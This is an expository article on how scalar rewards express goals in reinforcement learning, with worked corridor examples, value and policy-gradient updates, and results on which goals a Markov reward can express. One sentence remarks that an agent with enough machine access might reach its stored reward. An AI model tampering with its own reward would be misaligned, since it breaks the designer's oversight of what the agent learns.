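# How a scalar reward signal expresses goals and shapes what reinforcement learning agents learn

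## The reward signal and how an agent learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a single number, the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Engineers have used this method to train board-game programs, walking robots and, in recent years, large language models.

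The designer has to express nearly everything they want from the agent through the reward, which is a single number. A chess program usually earns +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. A robot in a maze might lose a point for each step it spends inside, so it scores higher if it escapes quickly. Both rewards express a goal in numbers, and when they do so poorly, the agent can become very good at something the designer didn't want.

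A reward carries little information because it only rates what the agent did. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, each training example comes with the right answer. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl*, a teaching page, compares a reward to a test grade, from which a student cannot work out the correct answers. The agent therefore has to try different actions, including some that look poor at the time, and compare the rewards that follow.

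### The loop of observation, action and reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the reinforcement learning problem as two systems, an agent and an environment, that take turns. At time $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$ and outputs an action $A_t$, which may depend on the whole history of earlier observations and actions. The environment receives the action and returns the next observation, which may depend on that same history and on chance. The agent is only the part that makes decisions, so a robot's cameras, motors and limbs belong to the environment.

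Most of the theory works with states rather than raw observations. A state describes the situation in enough detail to predict what follows from each action. In chess, the state is the position on the board plus a few facts such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. A single photograph of a moving ball is not a state, because it leaves out the ball's speed.

Silver and colleagues call reward a "special scalar observation", where a scalar is a single number. The environment emits a reward, which may be zero, at every time step to measure progress towards a goal at that instant. The number can come from a sensor, a formula or people. Silver and colleagues list clicks, thumbs-up buttons and questionnaires as possible sources, and point out that human feedback lets a designer pose goals that nobody can define in advance but that people recognise when they see them.

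Some reward signals give little indication of progress. AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind trained to play Go, chess and shogi, received a reward of 0 until the last move of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. For almost the whole game, the reward was the same whether the program was winning or losing.

### What sets reward apart from other observations

Even if reward is treated as an observation, it is usually not an input to the agent's policy, the decision rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In a typical program that learns a video game, the policy takes the screen image as input, and the learning algorithm uses the change in score to update the policy. Some researchers also give the policy the latest reward as an extra input, but standard methods don't require this.

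After training, the reward is often gone altogether. A chess program at a tournament does not need anyone to send it +1 when it wins, and a language model that people paid to rate its answers during training goes on answering when the raters have gone home. A finished agent of this kind follows a rule that past rewards shaped. It is loose talk to describe it as collecting reward, since there may be none to collect. (Systems that continue to learn in use are different, and their operators have to keep the reward running too.)

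The computation of the reward also lies outside the agent. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the lecture slides to their standard textbook, assign it to the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. An agent that could set its own reward would set it high and have no need to do the task. The boundary between agent and environment depends on what the agent can control, and has little to do with anatomy or knowledge. An animal's reward presumably arises inside its own brain, yet the formalism places it outside the agent. An agent may also know the complete formula for its reward and still find the task hard, much as a person can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve it.

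However, the mathematical model only assumes this and does nothing to enforce it. On a real computer, the reward is stored in memory, and an agent with enough access to the machine might reach it.

### The reward hypothesis

The usual justification for expressing a goal as a single number is the reward hypothesis, a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) give the same date, link to a page on Sutton's website, and also credit a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman, another computer scientist.

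Three words in the hypothesis need explaining. "Expected" means an average over chance, so a policy that earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise counts as much as one that always earns 5. "Cumulative" means that a poor reward now can be worth accepting for better ones later. "Received" is ambiguous, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They call a goal subjective if the agent observes the reward or can calculate it from what it observes, and objective if an outside observer, such as the designer, supplies the reward using information the agent lacks. Training a language model on human ratings is an example of an objective goal.

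Bowling and colleagues proved that the hypothesis holds only for preferences that meet certain conditions, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. In their slides, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer, "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

People sometimes confuse Sutton's reward hypothesis with the similarly named reward-is-enough hypothesis of Silver and colleagues. Sutton's hypothesis concerns only which goals a reward can express, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent would acquire while pursuing reward.

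### A five-cell corridor

In a small example environment, five cells stand in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts each episode (a separate attempt) in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at every step.

- Entering cell 5 delivers a parcel, pays 10 and ends the episode.
- Entering cell 1 from cell 2 collects a coin and pays 1.
- Every other move pays 0.

There are two versions. In version A, collecting the coin ends the episode. In version B, the episode continues and the coin reappears each time the agent leaves cell 1, so the agent can collect it again. Moving left from cell 1 in version B leaves the agent where it is and gives no reward. The intended goal in both versions is to deliver the parcel, and the coin is a small, nearby distraction.

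### Adding the rewards up

The return is the cumulative reward from a given step onwards, and there are three common ways to define it. Write $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows the action at time $t$. Where episodes end, at some final time $T$, a plain sum will do:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \cdots + R_T$$

If the task never ends, this sum can grow without limit. An agent that earns 1 at every step has an infinite total, and so does one that earns 2, so the totals cannot rank them. The discounted sum avoids this by multiplying each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay:

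$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 distant rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones. The remaining option is to maximise the average reward per step over the long run:

$$\bar{R} = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_n\right]$$

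In version A of the corridor, an agent that always moves right from cell 2 receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10. Their sum is 10, and their discounted sum is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. If a new episode starts as soon as the last one ends, the average reward is about 3.33 per step. An agent that goes left for the coin gets 1 on all three measures, so the delivery is better on each. In version B, an agent can go back and forth for coins as long as the episode lasts, and the choice of measure matters.

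One formula can cover all three. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from one step to the next, so that it depends on the observation and the action, and define the total over the first $n$ steps under a policy $\pi$ as

$$V_n^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + \gamma_1 R_2 + \gamma_1 \gamma_2 R_3 + \cdots + \gamma_1 \gamma_2 \cdots \gamma_{n-1} R_n\right]$$

Here $\gamma_1$ is the discount for the first step, $\gamma_2$ is the discount for the second, and so on. Each reward is multiplied by the discounts of all the steps before it. If $\gamma$ is always 1, the formula gives the undiscounted total, which also serves for the average. If $\gamma$ is a constant below 1, it gives the discounted sum. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 at the end of an episode excludes all later rewards, so the formula also covers episodic tasks. Because totals can be infinite, one policy counts as at least as good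 as another if, from some $n$ onwards, its $V_n$ never falls below the other's.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

Reward is different from value. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 earns no reward, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ cell 4 has a value of 10 for an agent that always moves right, because the delivery is one step away. Cell 3 has a value of 9 and cell 2 a value of 8.1. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, and much of reinforcement learning consists of methods for doing that.

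### Learning values: the temporal-difference update

The discounted return has a convenient property. The return from now equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step. So the estimated value of a state ought to equal the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state, at least on average. Where it does not, the gap between them is an error that the agent can correct at once, without waiting for the episode to finish:

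$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\right]$$

This is the temporal-difference update. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct each time.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, every estimate starts at zero, and the agent always moves right. In the first episode, the moves from cell 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 change nothing because the reward and the next cell's estimate are both zero, which makes the error zero. The last move earns a reward of 10, so the error is 10 and the estimate for cell 4 rises by half of that, to 5.

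In the second episode, the move from cell 2 to cell 3 again changes nothing. The agent then steps from cell 3 to cell 4, which has an estimate of 5. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and the estimate for cell 3 goes up by half of that, to 2.25. The estimate for cell 4 then rises from 5 to 7.5. The estimate for cell 2 doesn't change until the third episode, when its target is $0.9 \times 2.25 = 2.025$ and its estimate becomes 1.0125.

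| After episode | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| Limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Each episode carries the effect of the delivery reward back by one cell. If the start were a hundred moves from the goal, its estimate would stay at zero through ninety-nine perfect deliveries. An alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits until the episode ends and moves every estimate towards the return that followed. In the corridor, it would set cells 2, 3 and 4 to 4.05, 4.5 and 5 after a single episode. This is better in the corridor, but when chance plays a part, chance events throughout the episode add noise to every estimate, and in practice temporal-difference methods have usually learned faster on such tasks. They also work on tasks that never end. Mathematicians have proved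 that, for a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, temporal-difference estimates converge to the true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

So far the agent has only evaluated a policy it was given. To improve its own policy, it can keep an estimate for each action in each state and prefer the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this type, uses nearly the same update, but replaces the next state's estimate in the formula with the highest estimate among the actions available there.

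### Learning the policy directly: the policy-gradient update

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning mostly use a different family of methods, which adjusts the policy itself. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and it outputs a probability for every possible action. The agent acts, the return comes in, and the algorithm makes the actions it took more probable if the return was better than usual and less probable if it was worse:

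$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that most steeply raises the (log) probability of the action the agent took. The factor in brackets sets how far to move the parameters, and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline $b$ is often an average of recent returns. It leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less erratic.

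The corridor shows what the baseline does. Suppose that in version A the agent already moves right from cells 3 and 4, but in cell 2 goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. Half its episodes return 8.1 and half return 1, so the baseline is 4.55. Suppose also that the policy in cell 2 has one adjustable preference for each move, that the softmax formula turns these preferences into probabilities, and that $\alpha$ is 0.1. After a delivery, the return is 3.55 above the baseline, and the probability of moving right rises from 0.50 to about 0.59. After a coin, the return is 3.55 below the baseline, so moving left becomes less likely and the probability of moving right also rises to about 0.59. Without a baseline, the coin's return of 1, being positive, would have raised the probability of moving left to about 0.52.

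For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the choice of the next token, a word or a piece of one. The reward often comes once, at the end of the answer. It may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements, or from a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is correct. In the simplest version, this reward multiplies the update for every token. If a five-hundred-token answer contains one good idea and reaches a correct result, the update reinforces all five hundred choices, including the padding. It takes many answers to distinguish the useful choices from the rest.

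The formula uses only the reward's value. The algorithm does not differentiate the reward function or depend on how the value was produced, so a click or a test result can serve as a reward as well as an equation can. For the same reason, the update treats a mistaken reward exactly like a correct one.

Many practical systems combine the two approaches. Actor-critic methods train a policy with the policy-gradient update and also learn a value estimate to use as the baseline.

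### Defining the task and guiding the learning

A reward signal both defines the task and guides learning, and a designer can succeed at one while failing at the other. The signal defines the task by determining which policies are best. Someone with a full description of the corridor could work out the best policy on paper, regardless of the order in which an agent encounters the rewards. The signal also guides learning, because the agent's updates use the rewards it encounters along the way as evidence. Silver and colleagues even claim that learning over long or endless streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback.

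Sutton and Barto write on one slide that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it, and that the agent must be able to measure its success frequently. These requirements are hard to satisfy together. Rewarding a chess program for each piece it captures gives it frequent feedback but changes the task, so the program may learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Rewarding it only for wins preserves the task but gives the program little feedback to learn from.

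Version A of the corridor is a small example of the second problem. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the delivery is worth 8.1 from the start and the coin is worth 1, so the reward defines the intended task correctly. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at zero and moves left first. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate for moving left from cell 2 becomes 0.5, while the estimate for moving right is still 0. If the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will collect the coin in every episode from then on and never find out about cell 5.

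The usual remedy is to have the agent make some moves at random. If one move in ten is random, the agent goes right from cell 2 one time in twenty. Beyond that cell its estimates are all zero, so it chooses left or right with equal probability and has one chance in three of reaching cell 5 before it returns to cell 2. Fewer than two early episodes in a hundred therefore end in a delivery. Each failed trip makes the next less likely to succeed, because stepping back from cell 3 to cell 2 gives that leftward move a positive estimate. But the estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, and three deliveries that go directly from cell 2 to cell 5 are enough to raise the estimate for moving right to 1.01.

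## Checking whether a goal can be written as cumulative reward

Some reward will teach an agent to deliver a parcel to the end of a corridor, but no reward can express certain other goals. It helps a designer to know this before training. Researchers have developed general conditions that a goal must meet and a test that a computer can run on a particular task. Both need a definition of "goal" that doesn't mention reward, because otherwise every goal could be written as cumulative reward by definition.

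### What counts as a goal

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. Because outcomes can depend on chance, the preference must also rank lotteries over histories, such as a 90% chance of a delivery and a 10% chance of nothing. The preference is defined independently of the environment, so it must rank even histories that could never occur in it. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its lottery over histories is always at least as good as the other's.

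Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from behaviour instead. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can state her task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies;
- as a partial ordering of policies, in which she may leave some pairs unranked;
- as a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

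An ordering of trajectories can convey a task such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point in under twenty". A reward function expresses an ordering of policies if their values from the start state fall in the specified order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do. For a set of acceptable policies, a strict criterion requires all of them to tie for the highest value, while a loose one requires only that each have a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

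Whether a goal can be written as cumulative reward depends largely on how "goal" is defined. If a goal is a single deterministic policy, a suitable reward always exists. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write down that reward already knows the right action in every state, and hardly needs an agent to learn it. A ranking of all policies is harder to express but more useful. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prefer rankings because training often fails to reach the best policy, and the reward then has to distinguish better policies from worse ones among the rest.

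### Four conditions for a utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found four conditions, usually called axioms, under which a preference over lotteries amounts to maximising the average of some number. Bowling and colleagues apply the same four axioms to histories.

**Completeness.** For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness allows someone to like tea and coffee equally, but not to be unable to compare them.

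**Transitivity.** Someone who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to walking, also prefers the train to walking.

**Independence.** Suppose a person prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same weighting. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives the apple and the other the banana. The person must prefer the coin with the apple, however rarely it lands heads, because the coins differ only in what they give on heads.

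**Continuity** requires that if a person ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, some weighted coin flip between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to them as getting the banana for certain. A traveller who would not accept any risk of a crash, however small, for a shorter journey violates this condition.

If a preference meets all four conditions, some utility function $u$ gives each history a number such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher average utility. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit.

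Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find these numbers by giving the best outcome 1, the worst 0, and any outcome in between its break-even probability. Suppose that in the corridor, ignoring delay, the designer is indifferent between a coin for certain and a one-in-ten chance of a delivery. The coin then has a utility of 0.1, the delivery 1 and nothing 0. Multiplying these utilities by ten gives the corridor's rewards of 1, 10 and 0.

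### Why the four conditions are not enough

The four conditions already yield a reward of a sort. Write $h \cdot t$ for the history $h$ followed by one more step $t$, and pay the agent the change in utility that the step brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, so the reward hypothesis is almost trivially true. But the reward for each step depends on everything that happened before it.

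In version B of the corridor, the coin keeps coming back. If the designer wants only one coin, entering cell 1 should give a reward of 1 the first time and 0 every time after that. The correct reward for the same move between the same two cells therefore changes, so computing it requires a record of whether the agent has already collected a coin.

Remembering one fact is easy, but the four conditions allow the reward to depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Learning also becomes harder. With two possible actions per step, there are more than a million action sequences after twenty steps, and an agent that treats each as a separate situation will almost never see the same one twice. Standard algorithms therefore assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state, action and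 next state.

### Temporal γ-indifference and the Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues found the extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible, which they call temporal γ-indifference. The condition requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories, or lotteries over histories, $A$ and $B$, multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends only on $t$.

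A bare preference contains no numbers, so "shrinks by a factor" needs translating into a statement about lotteries. With $\sim$ for "is exactly as good as", the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

The fractions are probabilities. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, both are one half. For example, two friends might toss a fair coin to choose between a hike and a film, one of which requires an hour's drive first. Whichever outing requires the drive, the chances of a hike, a film and a drive are each one half. The condition requires the friends to be indifferent to which outing follows the drive, even if they much prefer the hike. When $\gamma(t) = 0.5$, the probabilities are two thirds and one third. The delayed outing counts for half as much, so the lottery gives it twice the probability.

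The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each single step such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where the empty history has utility 0, and the preferred lottery is again the one with the higher average utility. In words, the utility of a step followed by a history is the reward for the step plus the discounted utility of what follows.

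The proof takes only a few lines. Define $r(t)$ as the utility of the one-step history $t$. In the indifference condition, let $A$ be any history $h$ and let $B$ be the empty history. Equally good lotteries have equal average utility, so multiplying through by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives

$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t) \cdot 0 = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

which is the recursion. In the other direction, the recursion makes $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ and $u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)u(B)$ both equal to $r(t)$, and rearranging that equation brings back the indifference condition.

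In the corridor, with a discount of 0.9 at every step, the recursion gives 10 for the last move of a delivery, $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for the last two moves and $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ for all three. These match the values that the previous section derived in a different way. The discount is now part of the goal, because a designer's preferences, if they meet the five conditions, already determine how much delay matters. Changing $\gamma$ to speed up training may therefore change the goal.

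Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure to recover the reward and discount from the preference. It sorts all the single steps, along with each step taken twice in a row, and finds their break-even probabilities by repeated halving. Taking a step $t$ twice has utility $r(t) + \gamma(t)r(t)$, which gives the discount whenever $r(t)$ isn't zero. The sorting takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons for $n$ combinations of observation and action. A person could make those comparisons for the corridor in an afternoon, but hardly for a game that the agent sees as screen images.

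### Looser and stricter conditions

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had published related results a year earlier, with conditions of increasing strictness. The mildest, memorylessness, requires that the past not affect how someone ranks possible futures from the same state. This allows slightly more than a Markov reward, because it leads to a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows, and the multiplier can be greater than 1. For example, if a bonus in a video game doubles all later points, picking it up leaves the ranking of later moves unchanged but doubles the point differences between them.

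| Condition added to the four | Utility it leads to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | $r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$, with any $m(t)$ above 0 | A bonus that doubles all later points |
| Temporal γ-indifference | $r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, with $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1 | The corridor with a discount of 0.9 |
| Additivity | $r(t) + u(h)$ | Losing a point for each step in a maze |
| Path-obliviousness | $\phi(\text{last state}) - \phi(\text{first state})$ | Chess, where only the result counts |

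Additivity forces every multiplier to be 1, which leaves a plain sum of rewards. In practice, if part of a trajectory is already fixed, the designer can ignore it when deciding what would be best for the rest. Path-obliviousness is stricter still, because it requires any two routes between the same two states to be equally good. The goal then reduces to a score $\phi$ for each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give tennis as another example and contrast it with diving and figure skating, where judges mark the entire performance.

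A preference can satisfy the usual standards of rationality and be memoryless, meaning that it ignores the past as a Markov model suggests, yet still need a second number besides the reward at every step. This is a difficulty for the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues handle most of it by letting the discount vary from step to step, and they prove that their five conditions match memorylessness once the discount may exceed 1. Most reinforcement learning software uses one fixed discount, however, so a designer who relies on the theorem should check that a fixed discount is enough.

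### When the designer sees more than the agent

Bowling and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for a designer's goal if the five conditions apply to the designer's own observations. The designer then computes the rewards, discounts them, and sends them to the agent as numbers to add up.

This lets a Markov reward express more goals, because the designer can choose to record what the agent has done. Suppose that in version B the designer wants the agent to collect a coin before delivering the parcel. No reward that depends only on the agent's cell can capture this goal, because entering cell 5 should give a reward of 10 if the agent has been to cell 1 and 0 if it has not. A designer who records both the agent's cell and whether it has a coin can set the correct reward from the latest entry alone.

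But an agent that sees only its cell number may be unable to use such a reward. In cell 2, it has to go left before it has the coin and right afterwards. A policy that fixes one move for each cell either goes right from cell 2 and arrives without the coin, or always goes left there and never delivers it. Although the reward expresses the goal correctly, the agent still needs a memory or an extra input that shows whether it has the coin.

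### A task that no reward can express

Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. In a concrete version, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and switches rooms at every step, whatever it does. In each room it plays tune 1 or tune 2. The designer wants a different tune in each room and doesn't care which room gets which tune.

There are four policies. Write $V_{12}$ for the value of playing tune 1 on the left and tune 2 on the right, and so on for the others. The designer wants the policies 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22. With a discount of 0.9, the visits to the left room have a total weight of $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \cdots \approx 5.26$, and those to the right room have a weight of about 4.74. If $r$ is the reward for playing a given tune in a given room, the values are

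$$V_{12} = 5.26\,r(\text{left},1) + 4.74\,r(\text{right},2)$$

$$V_{21} = 5.26\,r(\text{left},2) + 4.74\,r(\text{right},1)$$

Adding these two values uses each of the four rewards once. Adding $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$ uses the same four rewards with the same weights, so

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

for any rewards at all. Suppose the wanted policies tie for best with a value of $M$. Then $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$ add up to $2M$ and neither can exceed $M$, so both equal $M$ as well. Any reward that makes the two wanted policies best also makes the two unwanted ones best. The loose criterion fails too, since two values that each beat both of the others could not have the same sum as them.

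The equation relies on the robot's tunes not affecting its movements, but Abel and colleagues show that the task can't be expressed as a Markov reward no matter how the actions move the agent or what the discount is. Under such a reward, if two actions are both optimal in one state, both stay optimal whichever optimal actions the agent takes in other states. The designer wants the choice in one room to depend on the choice in the other, which a reward for single steps cannot express.

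The loose criterion does help with a milder task, in which the designer accepts every policy except 22. No reward can make the three acceptable policies tie for best without 22 also tying. But if the designer gives a reward of 1 for tune 1 and 0 for tune 2, the values are 10 for policy 11, 5.26 for 12, 4.74 for 21 and 0 for 22, so every acceptable policy has a higher value than 22.

A more natural task with the same flaw is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The only acceptable policies are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down. No reward based on position and action makes those four policies better than all others.

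The two-room task violates what Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. The designer wants the robot to play tune 2 after tune 1 and tune 1 after tune 2, so the preference between the same two futures reverses depending on what came before. Discounting can only shrink the difference between those futures. A designer can look for goals of this kind by checking whether the best next action depends on something earlier that the state leaves out. Here, adding the last tune to the state is enough, because the designer can then reward each change of tune.

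### A preference about a state that never occurs

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample is weaker. It also has two states, but one action in the left-hand state keeps the agent there permanently. Alice accepts only the policy that takes this action on the left and action 1 on the right. An agent with that policy never reaches the right-hand state, so it behaves the same as an agent whose policy takes action 2 there. The two policies therefore have equal value under every reward.

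Bowling and colleagues reply that this is not a preference over outcomes. The two policies produce identical histories, so under their definition the designer must rank the policies equally. Abel and colleagues themselves call the two-room case the more interesting example.

The reply is fair but incomplete, because a designer may have good reason to care what a robot would do in a fire even if training never included one. In that case, the problem is with the training environment. Abel and colleagues mention, for a different purpose, that one can always add a new start state that leads to any chosen mixture of states. If some episodes begin in a room on fire, the reward can distinguish a robot that leaves from one that stays.

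### Testing a task with a linear program

For a small environment, an algorithm from Abel and colleagues can check automatically whether a reward function can express a task. It takes a complete description of the environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the numbers that maximize a quantity while satisfying linear equations and inequalities.

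This step lists the **neighbouring policies**, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, but each differs from only eight others in exactly one state. With twenty states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion policies, but each has only forty such neighbours.

**Calculate how often each policy visits each state and action.** For a policy $\pi$, the discounted frequency is

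$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ after $k$ steps and takes action $a$ there. The value of the policy is each reward times its frequency, added up over all states and actions. The frequencies don't depend on the rewards, so every value is a linear expression in the unknown rewards. For the two rooms they are:

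| Policy | Left, tune 1 | Left, tune 2 | Right, tune 1 | Right, tune 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wanted) | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| 21 (wanted) | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| 11 (neighbour) | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| 22 (neighbour) | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The strict criterion imposes two constraints. All acceptable policies must have equal value, and every neighbouring policy must have a value at least $\epsilon$ lower.

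**Make the margin as large as possible.** If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is above zero, the rewards that achieve it are the answer. If it is zero, the task is impossible. (Anyone who programs this should also set an upper and a lower limit on the rewards, because otherwise multiplying them all by ten multiplies the margin by ten.)

For the two rooms, the constraints are $V_{12} = V_{21}$, $V_{11} + \epsilon \le V_{12}$ and $V_{22} + \epsilon \le V_{12}$. Adding the two inequalities gives $V_{11} + V_{22} + 2\epsilon \le V_{12} + V_{21}$. The two sums of values are equal, so $\epsilon$ can't be positive and the verdict is "impossible". Version A of the corridor passes easily if "always move right" is the only acceptable policy. That policy has a value of 8.1 under the existing reward, while its three neighbours have values of 1, 0 and 0.

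Checking only the neighbours is enough, even though it leaves out billions of other policies. Any policy that isn't optimal can become optimal through a series of changes to one state at a time, none of which lowers its value. A series that starts from an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, because its first step outside would land on a neighbour, and the constraints make all neighbours worse. Some optimal policy must therefore be acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through a neighbour to reach that optimal policy, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every acceptable policy.

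Similar programs handle orderings of policies and of trajectories. The running time grows moderately with the size of the problem if rewards can be any real numbers. If every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether any such reward fits an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows.

A designer can't run the test on a task as complex as chess, because it needs the probability of every transition and a list of every acceptable policy, but can still run it on a miniature version of the task. In their extended abstract, Abel and colleagues suggest using the test to detect when the state leaves out something the task needs, as happened in the two rooms.

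### How often random tasks fail

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the test on small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward could express. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

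In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed as cumulative reward. More could be expressed under the loose criterion than under the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and most noticeably as those policies became less alike. This fits the two-room example, where the wanted policies differ in every state and the mixtures between them are unwanted. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they used.

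The share that passed is also a poor guide to how many real goals would pass. The sets of policies were random, whereas people tend to want particular outcomes, and a goal such as "reach the exit" makes whole families of similar policies acceptable or unacceptable together. The experiment does show that a set can fail without being specially built to do so.

Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from a reward designed by the algorithm. They used a well-known four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Under both, an agent next to the fire moves at right angles to the safe direction of progress until a slip carries it onward. They trained a Q-learning agent for 250 episodes of ten steps each, with either the designed reward or the usual +1 for the goal and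 −1 for the fire, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

With the designed reward, the agent soon settled on one of the two cautious policies. With the usual reward, it ended slightly short of a perfect match. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the two rewards convey different objectives, so this difference doesn't make the usual reward worse. The designed reward also had an advantage because the algorithm built it from a full description of the environment and the policies the agent was meant to find.

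### One reward for several environments

A reward that expresses a task in one environment may fail to express it in another. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments that share three states and two actions. From the start state, the agent moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 switches it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2.

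In the first environment, an agent that does this ends up in state 1 and stays there, so a reward of +1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 expresses the task. In the second, it ends up in state 2, so the two rewards must be swapped. No single reward for states works in both environments. Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit.

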